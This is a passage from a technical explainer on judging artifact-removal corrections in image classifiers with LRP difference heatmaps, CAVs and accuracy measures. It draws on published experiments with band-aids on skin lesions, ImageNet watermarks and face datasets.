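The first unit loses 0.64, 0.32 or 0.80 units of relevance, although the network and the image are the same in all three cases.

Passing relevance through unchanged preserves the sum, but it assigns 1.48 to the second unit, although the image produced an activation of only 1 and the projection added the rest. LRP-0 treats the projection as a linear layer with weights $I - vv^\top$ and bias $vv^\top z$, and the missing 0.04 is the share assigned to the bias.

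LRP-0 has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the correction. Anders and colleagues show that the projection can merge with a linear layer above it, whose weights $w$ and bias $b$ become

$$w' = (I - vv^\top)\,w, \qquad b' = b + w^\top v\,v^\top z$$

In the example, the new weights are $(0.84, 1.12, 1)$ and the new bias is 0.04. LRP-0 then assigns the units relevances of 1.68, 1.12 and 3, the same as with a separate projection.

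The ordinary gradient is the wrong choice because it multiplies the relevances by the projection's weights and ignores how much each unit contributed. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the library computes relevance by overwriting the gradients of PyTorch modules, the building blocks of a network, and works only on networks made entirely of them. If the projection is written as a bare function, Zennit has no module to attach a rule to, so the ordinary gradient would remain in place and could end up in the heatmap by accident.

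The projection can also produce negative activations, even directly after a ReLU. Activations of $(0, 0, 3)$ become $(0.16, -0.12, 3)$. LRP-$\gamma$ is meant to enlarge positive contributions, but with a negative input it enlarges a negative one instead. LRP-0 or LRP-$\varepsilon$ is therefore safer in the layer directly above the projection, and the original model needs the same rule there.

### When the difference repeats the CAV-predictor heatmap

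With LRP-0, the differences in the example are 0.32, −0.12 and 0. These are exactly 0.2 times the starting relevance of the CAV-predictor, $(1.6, -0.6, 0)$. The same relation holds whenever everything above the cut is linear and LRP-0 is the rule there:

$$R_j - R'_j = (v^\top w)\, a_j v_j$$

The difference heatmap is then the CAV-predictor heatmap multiplied by a single number, $v^\top w$, which measures how strongly the class score depends on the CAV. This applies to a ResNet corrected just before its final pooling, because only averaging and one linear layer remain.

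In this situation, it is unsurprising if both heatmaps mark the band-aid, and their agreement doesn't confirm that the mitigation found the right feature. The difference heatmap adds only the size and sign of the multiplier. If the multiplier is near zero, the class score hardly depended on the CAV. If it is negative, the colours reverse. With non-linear layers above the cut, the relation is no longer exact, and the difference heatmap can show something that the CAV-predictor heatmap does not.

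### Opposite colour conventions

Papers from the same research group use opposite colours in their difference heatmaps. Anders and colleagues use red for regions that lost relevance. *Navigating Neural Space*, by Pahde and colleagues, subtracts the original model's relevance from the corrected model's, so red shows regions that gained relevance. After a successful mitigation, a band-aid that had supported the class is red in the first paper and blue in the second.

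Under the second convention, red also means different things in the two kinds of heatmap. A red band-aid in a class heatmap indicates that the network relies on it, while in the difference heatmap it would mean that the mitigation had increased its relevance. The safest way to read a published example is to find the order of subtraction in the caption and check it against the two class heatmaps.

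### Raw relevance and shares of the total

Scaling the two class heatmaps separately before subtracting them can change the colours. Suppose an image has one artifact and one object, each a single pixel for simplicity:

| | Artifact | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance before | 6 | 4 |
| Relevance after | 1 | 3 |
| Raw difference | +5 | +1 |
| Difference between shares of the total | +0.35 | −0.35 |
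| Difference after dividing by each maximum | +0.67 | −0.33 |

In the raw difference, both regions are red because both lost relevance. But the object's share of the total rose from 40% to 75%, so the object is blue when the software subtracts shares instead. Both results are correct, but only the raw difference shows that the object now contributes less to the score.

The relevance shares in each heatmap add up to 1, so the differences between the two heatmaps add up to 0. If the artifact's share falls, the share of some other region must rise and appear blue, even if the network uses that region exactly as it did before. Blue on the object is therefore weak evidence that the mitigation made the network rely more on it.

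Dividing each heatmap by its maximum can hide a successful mitigation. If the artifact's relevance falls from 10 to 5 and the object's stays at 2, the artifact is still the strongest region, so its scaled value stays at 1. It looks neutral in the difference heatmap, although it lost half its relevance. The object's unchanged relevance is scaled to 0.2 before and 0.4 after, so the object turns blue.

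Pahde and colleagues subtract normalised heatmaps in *Navigating Neural Space*, so an apparent gain in relevance on a mole may partly reflect a loss of relevance on the band-aid. Anders and colleagues also normalise by the largest absolute relevance, and they mention this as a possible reason why, in one result, an artifact seemed to gain relevance after a mitigation meant to remove it.

Shares are still useful after fine-tuning, which can make a network more confident in general. If every logit and every relevance value doubles, the raw difference is blue wherever the relevance was positive, but the shares stay the same. Where relevance has both signs, each share should be a fraction of the total absolute relevance, because the signed total may be close to zero.

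The raw difference is the better default, and the difference between shares can be shown as a labelled supplement. If the raw values need scaling for display, dividing both heatmaps by the same positive number preserves the sign of every difference.

### Changes in negative relevance

"Lost relevance" is easy to misread when a region counted against the class. All of the red entries in this table have the same difference:

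| Before | After | Difference | Colour | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +2 | red | Evidence for the class became weaker |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | red | Evidence for the class became evidence against it |
| −1 | −3 | +2 | red | Evidence against the class became stronger |
| −3 | −1 | −2 | blue | Evidence against the class became weaker |

A region whose relevance goes from −1 to −3 turns red even though it now influences the score more. Someone who reads red as "the network uses this less" would conclude the opposite of what happened.

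This matters most for a melanoma next to a band-aid. Suppose the band-aid contributes −4 to the melanoma logit in the original model and 0 in the corrected one. The mitigation has completely removed the band-aid's contribution, but the difference is −4, so the band-aid is blue. In the nevus heatmap of the same photograph, a band-aid whose contribution went from 4 to 0 would be red.

Subtracting absolute values would make blue mean more influence and red mean less, whatever the original sign. But a region that went from 1 to −1 would appear neutral, even though its effect on the class had reversed. No single difference heatmap avoids both problems, so the two class heatmaps should appear next to the difference heatmap.

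### A control for fine-tuning

A-ClArC and RR-ClArC continue to train the network, and further training changes heatmaps even without a mitigation. The control is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned for equally long with the same settings but without the shift or the penalty. Suppose it gives these results for the artifact and object from the scaling example:

| | Original | Control | Corrected | Original minus corrected | Control minus corrected |
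|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Object | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The artifact lost 5 units of relevance, 1 from fine-tuning alone and 4 from the mitigation. The object's loss is not due to the mitigation, because the object lost just as much in the control.

Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a control model on unmodified images for ten epochs (passes through the training data). Every two epochs, they plotted how the heatmaps of the control and the A-ClArC model differed from the original model's. Readers can compare the two rows to see whether a change is specific to the mitigation. Pahde and colleagues subtract the heatmap of a model trained without the penalty from that of the model trained with it. Apart from the normalisation, their difference heatmaps therefore correspond to the last column of the table with the signs reversed.

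Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned all their models for ten epochs, including the uncorrected one. P-ClArC doesn't require fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned the model before applying it so that all the models would have the same amount of training.

The control should have the same frozen layers as the corrected model. Otherwise its lower layers may change during training, and the difference heatmap will mix those changes with the effect of the mitigation. Training several controls with different random seeds shows how much the heatmaps vary by chance. If the band-aid's relevance differs by 2 units between controls, a drop of 2 units after the mitigation is weak evidence that the mitigation had an effect.

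P-ClArC without fine-tuning needs a different control, such as a random direction in place of the CAV. Anders and colleagues used random directions to check accuracy on coloured digits, and the same control works for heatmaps. The random shift should be as large as the real one, because in a layer with many thousands of values, an image may barely differ from the clean mean along a random direction. Projecting that direction out could then leave the heatmap unchanged only because the shift was tiny.

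## What difference heatmaps have shown in published cases

Anders and colleagues published difference heatmaps for artifacts in ImageNet, ISIC 2019 and Adience. All of them use VGG-16 networks and show lost relevance in red. On ImageNet, they tested both of their mitigation methods. A-ClArC fine-tunes the network after adding the artifact to images of all classes, while P-ClArC removes the artifact's direction without retraining. The fine-tuning results are easier to interpret because each has a control network fine-tuned on unmodified images.

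### Fine-tuning with pasted artifacts

In the first experiment, the researchers cut artifacts out of affected photographs and pasted them into training images from 100 ImageNet classes. They then tested the corrected model and the control on validation images that all contained the pasted artifact. The table describes the difference heatmaps for one photograph per artifact, each relative to the original model.

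| Artifact | Corrected model | Control | Corrected model's accuracy on pasted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on garbage trucks | watermark loses relevance throughout training | gains and losses along edges all over the image | almost the same as the control's |
| Chinese characters on cartons | characters lose relevance, mostly at the high-contrast right end | characters gain relevance, cartons lose it | clearly higher |
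| Jigsaw cutting pattern | pattern away from the main object loses relevance, though this is hard to see | smaller loss on the pattern | about 50%, while the control's collapses |
| Mannequins wearing stoles | mannequin loses relevance | part of the stole loses relevance | slightly higher |

Ordinary fine-tuning was a useful control in the carton example. It increased the relevance of the characters, so the drop in their relevance in the corrected model is very likely due to the mitigation.

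Anders and colleagues call the garbage-truck result somewhat surprising because the watermark clearly lost relevance, yet the corrected model was at best very slightly more accurate than the control. There was probably little to improve, since pasting in the watermark hardly harmed either model. A feature can contribute to a score without changing the prediction. For example, if a photograph of a dog has logits of 12 for "dog" and 3 for "garbage truck", and the watermark adds 4 to the second logit, the network still predicts "dog" by 12 to 7. Removing those 4 units would change the heatmap of a truck but not the accuracy on dogs.

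Two smaller artifacts, a trader's watermark on cartons and the rounded corners on stoles, also had little effect on accuracy in either model. Random cropping during training may often have cut off the trader's watermark. Anders and colleagues conclude that pasting works for some prominent artifacts but may have no significant effect with others.

### Fine-tuning with a CAV

In the second experiment, the researchers added a CAV to the activations instead of pasting pixels. They tried layers 0 (the input), 4 and 10, and show difference heatmaps for the layer where the corrected model was most accurate.

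In the jigsaw pattern example, the input was an image of a puzzle with a panda on it. Relevance decreased on the puzzle-piece shapes in the upper right and lower left, and increased on the panda's head. In the control, relevance decreased slightly on the upper-right shape and barely changed on the lower-left ones.

In the mountain-bike photograph, the grey border lost relevance while the bike and its rider gained it. The same regions changed throughout the ten epochs of fine-tuning, and only the strength of the change varied, whereas in the control the regions kept shifting. This stability is useful evidence because a change that appears in one epoch and disappears in the next may just be random drift.

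The corrected model and the control are harder to tell apart for the mannequin head, where the correction worked best at layer 10. Their difference heatmaps look similar, but the corrected model lost relevance more completely on the head and less on the lower part of the stole, which is the object the network should recognise.

The method failed on the coloured pattern that appears in some ocarina photographs. Neither the corrected model nor the control lost relevance on the whole pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that the CAV didn't capture the pattern properly, either because the pattern looks different in every photograph or because the example images didn't define it precisely enough.

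The corrected ocarina model did far better than the control in the accuracy test, which missed the fault visible in the difference heatmap. The test added the artifact to images using the same CAV as the fine-tuning, so it could only show that the network had become insensitive to that CAV. Suppose the real pattern raises two units by 1 each, the class score is their sum, and the CAV covers only the first unit. If fine-tuning reduces the first unit's weight to zero, adding the CAV has no effect and the model passes the test, but the real pattern still adds 1 to the score.

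### Projection on ImageNet

P-ClArC produced the following changes in six artifacts, with three photographs for each:

| Artifact | Projection at layer 4 | Projection at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop lid | outline loses much of its relevance | parts of the picture printed on the lid also lose relevance |
| Border of mountain-bike pictures | border loses relevance | less precise |
| Rounded corners on stole pictures | corners lose relevance | blue stole loses relevance, corners gain it |
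| Mannequin head | less successful | head loses relevance, stole gains it |
| Coloured pattern on ocarinas | less successful | pattern loses relevance |
| Upper body | less successful | body loses relevance, swimming trunks gain it |

Projection at layer 10 had an effect on the ocarina pattern, where fine-tuning had failed. The fine-tuning may therefore have failed because of the photograph, the layer or the training rather than the pattern itself.

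For the laptop lid, projection worked best at layer 4, which was later than expected. When Anders and colleagues clustered heatmaps with SpRAy, the laptop class had separated best at the input. They suggest that the later layer represents the lid more consistently across images. Clustering can thus indicate whether to start with early or late layers, but not which layer to use.

The most instructive failure involved the rounded corners. The CAV-predictor heatmaps had marked the corners at both layers, but the layer-10 projection mainly affected the blue stole, which appears in all the example images. Anders and colleagues think that the CAV represents both features, and that projection removes the simpler corners at the early layer and the more complex stole at layer 10. Several non-linear layers follow layer 10, so a direction with only a small stole component could still change the class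 score mainly through the stole.

The corners may only appear to gain relevance because the researchers divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value. If the stole was the strongest region before the projection, a drop in its relevance would raise the scaled values of the corners even if their unscaled relevance stayed the same.

### Band-aids on skin lesions

For ISIC 2019, Anders and colleagues show three photographs of moles with coloured band-aids. After projection at layer 4, the band-aids lost relevance, but so did the mole in two of the three photographs. After projection at layer 10, the band-aids lost a lot of relevance and the moles gained some. Anders and colleagues call the lesion a melanoma in the figure's caption, but in the text they say all three photographs belong to the class "melanocytic nevus".

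The researchers conclude that the projection at layer 10 shifted the network's focus to the moles and reduced the risk of harmful misclassifications. The heatmaps support the claim about focus better than the claim about risk, because the dangerous case is a melanoma next to a band-aid, and none of the three photographs shows one.

The moles may appear blue because the later layers respond more strongly to them once the band-aid signal is gone. Part of the gain could also come from scaling, if the researchers scaled these heatmaps like the ImageNet ones. The gain can't come from learning, because P-ClArC changes no weights.

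### Shirt collars on men and women

The face classifier had learned to treat shirt collars as a sign of "male". Anders and colleagues projected out a collar CAV at layer 10 and compared photographs of men and women, with and without collars.

In photographs of men with collars, the collar lost relevance and the face gained it. Uncovered ears also lost relevance, as their faint red in the CAV-predictor heatmaps had suggested. This may not be a bad thing, since earlier LRP work had found that face classifiers use visible ears as a sign of "male". But nobody had decided to remove ears as a cue, and a user who trusted the label "collar CAV" would not have known about the change.

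In photographs of women with collars, the collar did not reliably lose relevance. In one photograph it gained relevance, and most of the loss was around the eyes and hairline. Anders and colleagues attribute this to the CAV, which they fitted only on men because the dataset contains few women with collars.

The losses around the eyes support this explanation, but the gain on the collar could also be a sign of success. If LRP started from the "female" logit for these photographs, a collar would have counted as evidence against the class, and it would turn blue in the difference heatmap once the network stopped using it. The two class heatmaps would show which explanation is right, but the figure includes only the CAV-predictor heatmap and the difference heatmap for each face.

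The researchers also looked at faces whose predicted class changed. The network had misclassified one woman as a man and now classified her correctly, but the "collar" that lost relevance was a pearl necklace. In a photograph labelled "male" that also showed a woman's face, the woman's face gained relevance and the prediction changed to "female". In another photograph, part of a man's collar lost relevance, yet the network became more confident that he was male. Anders and colleagues think the bright colours of his clothing may explain this. Overall, accuracy fell because more predictions went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

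### Classifier CAVs against pattern-CAVs

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues used difference heatmaps to compare types of CAV. They used RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's sensitivity to a CAV during fine-tuning, to correct a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019. For each of three artifacts, band-aids, rulers and skin markers (ink that doctors draw on the skin), they did this once with an SVM's weights as the CAV and once with a pattern-CAV. For band-aids, the CAV came from the twelfth of the network's 13 convolutional layers.

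With the pattern-CAVs, all three artifacts lost a lot of relevance and the moles gained some. With the SVM CAVs, the heatmaps changed little. Further examples in the appendix include CAVs from three other linear classifiers, which also had limited effect. (In this paper, blue marks lost relevance.)

The comparison may be flawed because Pahde and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for each CAV on validation images, and the chosen strengths differ. The penalty was five times as strong for the pattern-CAV as for the SVM on band-aids, and 20 times as strong on rulers. A stronger penalty might change the heatmap more, regardless of the CAV. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern-CAV also had the larger effect where the penalties were equal. They were equal for the pattern-CAV and the SVM on skin markers, and for the pattern-CAV and the three other classifiers on band-aids.

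This result would be expected if the SVM CAVs point away from the change the artifacts cause, because the penalty then leaves most of the network's sensitivity in place.

The gain on the moles may partly result from normalising the heatmaps. But RR-ClArC, unlike P-ClArC, retrains the upper layers, so the network may also have learned to rely more on the mole.

### Heatmaps side by side

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues show heatmaps from before and after a correction side by side, without subtracting one from the other. The heatmaps cover artifacts they inserted themselves, a black circle in 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and a timestamp in 10% of the images with disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of digestive-tract images. They trained a VGG-16 on each dataset and corrected it with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the gradient at pixels inside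 a mask of the artifact.

Before the correction, relevance was concentrated on the circle or the timestamp. Afterwards, it had moved to medically relevant parts of the image. Unlike a difference heatmap, separate before and after heatmaps also show how much relevance remains on the artifact.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because LRP relevance is related to the gradients that RRR penalises, so the training partly optimises for a cleaner heatmap.

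In the same network with the black circle, P-ClArC left less relevance on the artifact than RRR did, but the corrected network performed poorly on test images with the circle added. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the lack of retraining, since the network had lost its shortcut and had no chance to learn a replacement. A mitigation can therefore reduce the artifact's relevance in the heatmap without helping the network classify the image better.

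### Regularities across the cases

Mitigation at an early layer tended to remove relevance most cleanly from artifacts that always occupy the same pixels, such as borders and lids. Mannequin heads, upper bodies and band-aids needed a later layer. Delzer and Bender also advise choosing the layer according to the concept and the network, but they cite the experiments by Anders and colleagues, so their advice is not independent confirmation.

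When a mitigation went wrong, the region that lost relevance by mistake often showed something that appeared with the artifact in the example images, such as the stole with the rounded corners or ears with collars. Erogullari and colleagues found the same kind of overlap under controlled conditions, when their timestamp CAV also responded to the white box that often appeared with the timestamp. Unexpected red outside the artifact is therefore a useful clue to what else the CAV responds to. The remedy is to find example images in which the two features occur separately, if the dataset has any.

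The CAV-predictor heatmap usually predicted which regions would lose relevance. The clearest exception was the rounded corners at layer 10, which shows that a good CAV-predictor heatmap can't replace the difference heatmap.

### How far a few chosen images can be trusted

All these observations rest on very few photographs. The fine-tuning experiments show one per artifact, and the projections on ImageNet and ISIC 2019 show three. Even if the researchers had drawn the photographs at random, three successes out of three would be weak evidence. A mitigation that worked on only 37% of images would succeed on all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If the researchers picked the clearest examples, the true success rate could be even lower.

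The choice of network and layer can have the same effect. Pahde and colleagues show difference heatmaps for VGG-16, where the pattern-CAV reduced the band-aid's share of relevance from 51% to 31%. Readers who saw only these heatmaps would not suspect that in ResNet-18 the share stayed at 26% after the correction, whichever CAV was used. Anders and colleagues show the fine-tuning heatmaps only for each artifact's best layer, although their projection figures include weaker layers and failures.

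The people who judged the heatmaps also knew where the artifact was and what the mitigation was supposed to do, so they could easily count a faint red patch on a band-aid as a success and overlook a similar patch on the skin. The projection cases have no control heatmaps either.

A more convincing study would choose the photographs at random before anyone had seen their heatmaps. It would include images from other classes with the artifact pasted in, and mix in heatmaps from a control without telling the judges which were which. A result such as 17 successes in 20 photographs, against 4 in 20 for the control, would be much stronger evidence than any published example.

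## Confirming a shift with measurements

A difference heatmap can show that relevance has moved away from a band-aid, but not whether the network now recognises a melanoma beside one. To find out, researchers use a whole test set to measure the share of relevance on the artifact, the accuracy with and without the artifact, and the network's sensitivity to the artifact's CAV. These measurements often conflict, because each can improve while the network stays the same or gets worse.

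### Artifact relevance

Artifact relevance is the share of total absolute relevance that falls inside a mask $M$ drawn around the artifact:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{d \in M} |R_d|}{\sum_d |R_d|}$$

If a band-aid has 4 units of relevance, the mole 5 and a ruler −1, the band-aid's share is 4/10, or 40%.

The share also depends on the rest of the image. If retraining raises the mole's relevance from 5 to 15, the band-aid's share falls to 20%, even though the band-aid still adds 4 units to the score. Because the share uses absolute values, it stays the same if the band-aid's relevance changes from 4 to −4. Even a successful correction rarely brings the share to zero, since some relevance falls inside any mask by chance.

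### Accuracy with and without the artifact

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on images without the artifact. Biased accuracy is the same share after somebody has inserted the artifact into test images of every class:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{biased}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : \hat y(x_i^{+}) = y_i \,\}\big|$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is image $i$ with the artifact, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $y_i$ is the true class. A large gap between clean and biased accuracy means the artifact changes predictions.

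How far biased accuracy can fall depends on the mix of classes. If half of the test images show moles, a network that classifies every image with a band-aid as a mole still scores 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for each class reveals this failure. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the insertion itself, as with the patches that Nauta and colleagues pasted.

### Sensitivity to the CAV

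Kim and colleagues introduced a score called TCAV (Testing with CAVs) along with CAVs themselves. It uses the rate at which a class score $f$ changes when the activations $a$ move along the CAV $v$. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which that rate is positive. Pahde and colleagues compute it on the set $X_b$ of images that contain the artifact and report its distance from 0.5:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_b : \nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_b|}, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{TCAV} = |\mathrm{TCAV} - 0.5|$$

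The distance ranges from 0, when the artifact's direction raises the score as often as it lowers it, to 0.5, when the direction always raises the score or always lowers it.

The score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. Network B from the toy example computes its nevus logit as $a_1 + 2a_2$, where $a_1$ responds to band-aids, so its sensitivity to the band-aid direction is 1 for every image and the distance is 0.5. If a mitigation reduces the weight on $a_1$ to 0.01, it removes 99% of the reliance, but the distance is still 0.5. Conversely, a network with a sensitivity of 10 for half the images and −10 for the other half has a distance of 0.

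Projection can also make the measure misleading. A gradient taken below the projection step has no component along the CAV, so no image has a positive sensitivity. The TCAV score is then 0 and the distance is 0.5, the worst possible value, even though the network can't respond to the CAV. A gradient taken above the projection step can still point along the CAV, although the activations there no longer vary in that direction. Reporting the average sensitivity alongside the distance avoids some of this confusion. Every version of the measure depends on the quality of the CAV.

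### Less relevance in a worse network

Bareeva and colleagues tested projection (P-ClArC) and their conditional version of it (R-ClArC) on images of artificial birds in two classes. They added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled them as class 1, so the networks learned to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. R-ClArC applies the projection only if the network predicts class 1, or only if a separate detector finds the box.

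| Network and correction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with box | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, original | 98.8% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| VGG-16, projection | 59.9% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| VGG-16, if class 1 predicted | 98.8% | 27.3% | 11.3% |
| VGG-16, if box detected | 95.2% | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-18, original | 98.8% | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| ResNet-18, projection | 40.1% | 100.0% | 17.9% |
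| ResNet-18, if class 1 predicted | 40.1% | 100.0% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-18, if box detected | 97.6% | 97.0% | 18.0% |

In VGG-16, projection cut artifact relevance almost in half, and both accuracies fell. The accuracy percentages fit a test set of 33 images with the box, all of class 0, and 167 without it, of which 67 belong to class 0 and 100 to class 1. The projected VGG-16 classified 100 of the 167 images without the box correctly and none of the 33 with it, which is the result of assigning every image to class 1. The projected ResNet-18 classified 67 images without the box and all 33 with it correctly, which is the result of assigning every image to class 0. Its perfect accuracy on images with the box is therefore not evidence that it can tell the classes apart.

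Making the correction depend on the predicted class restored VGG-16's clean accuracy to 98.8%, but its accuracy with the box only returned to the original 27.3%, because the correction acted only on images that the network had already assigned to class 1 and projection did not change those predictions. The correction halved artifact relevance without improving either accuracy over the original network.

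The ResNet-18 with a box detector's results of 97.6% and 97.0% could reflect a real repair, but the rule "if there is a box, answer class 0" would do just as well, because projection turned every answer into "class 0" and all the box images belonged to class 0. Distinguishing a real repair from this rule would require testing class 1 birds with a box.

Clean accuracy fell even more, from 91.8% to 4.6%, when Bareeva and colleagues removed ten artifacts at once from a VGG-16 trained on ten classes of birds. Adding the class condition restored it to 91.8%.

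The skin-lesion experiments corrected for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections, and measured accuracy on images without these artifacts and on a test set in which every image had a reflection pasted in. The conditional column shows results for the version of the correction that depends on the predicted class.

| Network | Clean: original | Projection | Conditional | With reflection: original | Projection | Conditional |
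|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

Both methods reduced the relevance on the reflections in every network. Plain projection improved the classification of images with reflections only for VGG-16. The conditional version improved it for all three networks and lowered accuracy on clean images much less.

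Accuracy alone can be misleading when classes differ in size. After projection, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.5% but an F1 score of only 8.5%. The F1 score combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes. A network that assigned every image to the largest of the eight classes would get the same two scores.

### Three inserted artifacts in medical images

Pahde and colleagues compared corrections on three medical image datasets, after inserting an artifact into one class of each. They used the black circle in ISIC 2019 and the timestamp in HyperKvasir. In CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, they brightened 10% of the images that show an enlarged heart.

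Below, "mask penalty" stands for RRR and "CAV penalty" for RR-ClArC, the two corrections that retrain the network. The uncorrected network had the same fine-tuning without a penalty. These are the results for ResNet-50, using the true masks for the mask penalty:

| Artifact and correction | Clean accuracy | Biased accuracy | Artifact relevance | TCAV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, none | 87% | 28% | 55% | 0.17 |
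| Circle, mask penalty | 84% | 51% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Circle, CAV penalty | 86% | 76% | 42% | 0.00 |
| Circle, projection | 82% | 59% | 44% | 0.07 |
| Circle, conditional projection | 87% | 60% | 42% | 0.07 |
| Timestamp, none | 97% | 62% | 51% | 0.30 |
| Timestamp, mask penalty | 97% | 82% | 45% | 0.30 |
| Timestamp, CAV penalty | 97% | 96% | 34% | 0.07 |
| Timestamp, projection | 83% | 92% | 18% | 0.11 |
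| Timestamp, conditional projection | 97% | 92% | 19% | 0.11 |
| Brightness, none | 81% | 44% | – | 0.33 |
| Brightness, CAV penalty | 82% | 79% | – | 0.00 |
| Brightness, projection | 72% | 76% | – | 0.30 |
| Brightness, conditional projection | 81% | 76% | – | 0.30 |

The CAV penalty had the highest biased accuracy for all three artifacts and barely lowered clean accuracy. For the timestamp, projection lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, a loss that the conditional version avoided. Yet projection ranked first among the timestamp corrections on artifact relevance, leaving 18% of the relevance on the timestamp, against 34% with the CAV penalty.

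The mask penalty, by contrast, raised biased accuracy for the circle from 28% to 51%, while artifact relevance barely changed and the TCAV distance got slightly worse. This correction would have looked like a failure from the heatmaps.

The brightness rows have no value for artifact relevance because brightening changes the whole X-ray. A mask around the artifact would have to cover every pixel, so the share of relevance inside it would be 100% before and after any correction. A smaller mask would be arbitrary. LRP could still assign relevance to the ribs or the heart, but the heatmap can't show how much is due to their shape and how much to their brightness. Biased accuracy can still be measured, since brightening any test image is easy, and a CAV can still be fitted, since that requires only labels for whole images.

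For brightness, projection raised biased accuracy from 44% to 76% but hardly changed the TCAV distance. This may be because the gradient came from above the projection, where it can still point along the CAV. The CAV penalty's perfect distances of 0.00 are also weaker evidence than they look, because the penalty trains the network to reduce the gradient that TCAV uses.

### Other networks and signals

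The ranking of the methods changed with the network. In VGG-16, the mask penalty did best on the circle. It raised accuracy on images with the circle from 25% to 73% and cut artifact relevance from 45% to 5%. Projection left artifact relevance at 21%. (Pahde and colleagues write that projection had the lowest artifact relevance here, but their table contradicts this.) Projection also reduced clean accuracy from 85% to 42%, below its 58% on images with the circle. A closed or reversed gap between the two accuracies therefore doesn't prove that the model was repaired if clean accuracy collapses.

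For a vision transformer, Pahde and colleagues reported sensitivity instead of the TCAV distance. The CAV penalty reduced sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0.00, but biased accuracy rose only from 27% to 31%. The artifact probably still affected the output through directions that the CAV did not cover. The mask penalty left a sensitivity of 0.24 but raised biased accuracy to 59%.

The fourth test used heart recordings (ECGs), so the region mask was a time window. The artifact was static noise in the first second of one signal, and it appeared in half of the training records with thickened heart muscle. Before any correction, the network wrongly reported thickened heart muscle in 43% of the biased records that should have been negative, against 0% of the clean ones. Overall accuracy was still 94% on the biased test set, compared with 96% on clean records, because errors in one of many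 possible diagnoses barely affect it.

The false positive rate fell to 9% with the CAV penalty and 2% with projection. With the mask penalty, the rate fell to 32%, but artifact relevance rose from 48% to 57%.

### Corrections when data are scarce

Most of these experiments had plenty of images for tuning the corrections. Delzer and Bender compared corrections on the small datasets from their SpRAy tests, where the rarest combinations of class and artifact usually had only eight training images and two validation images. They applied every method to the same ResNet-18 and evaluated the results on larger test sets.

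Because the artifact occurs in both classes, there are four groups of images, one for each class with the artifact and one for each class without it. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest. Ordinary accuracy would mostly reflect the large groups. One network that classified tissue samples had 99.0% accuracy on its validation images, but on the test set its average group accuracy was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

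Besides projection and the CAV penalty, the comparison included three other methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network, with more weight on the groups where it does badly.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's prediction. An expert picks out those whose true class has not changed, and they join the training data with their original labels.

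The table shows average group accuracy in percent. Methods that need the true group labels have access to them. In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class has that class's usual form of the artifact. In the asymmetric versions, this is true of only one class, and the other is evenly split.

| Task (artifact) | Original | Projection | CAV penalty | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
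| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
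| Cancer tissue (hospital), symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Cancer tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets, but only CFKD had help from a second network, trained on balanced data, which Delzer and Bender used in place of a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network had often already memorised.

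Projection improved results on every dataset here, which is surprising given the collapses that Bareeva and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the network after projecting, so it could learn to use other evidence.

Average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. On the symmetric smiling data, Group DRO raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. On the asymmetric tissue data, the CAV penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9% and left the average almost unchanged.

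Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison on five datasets with group labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method. The CAV penalty was the least stable. Its average on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. On the symmetric squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the SpRAy labels for that dataset were nearly identical to the true ones.

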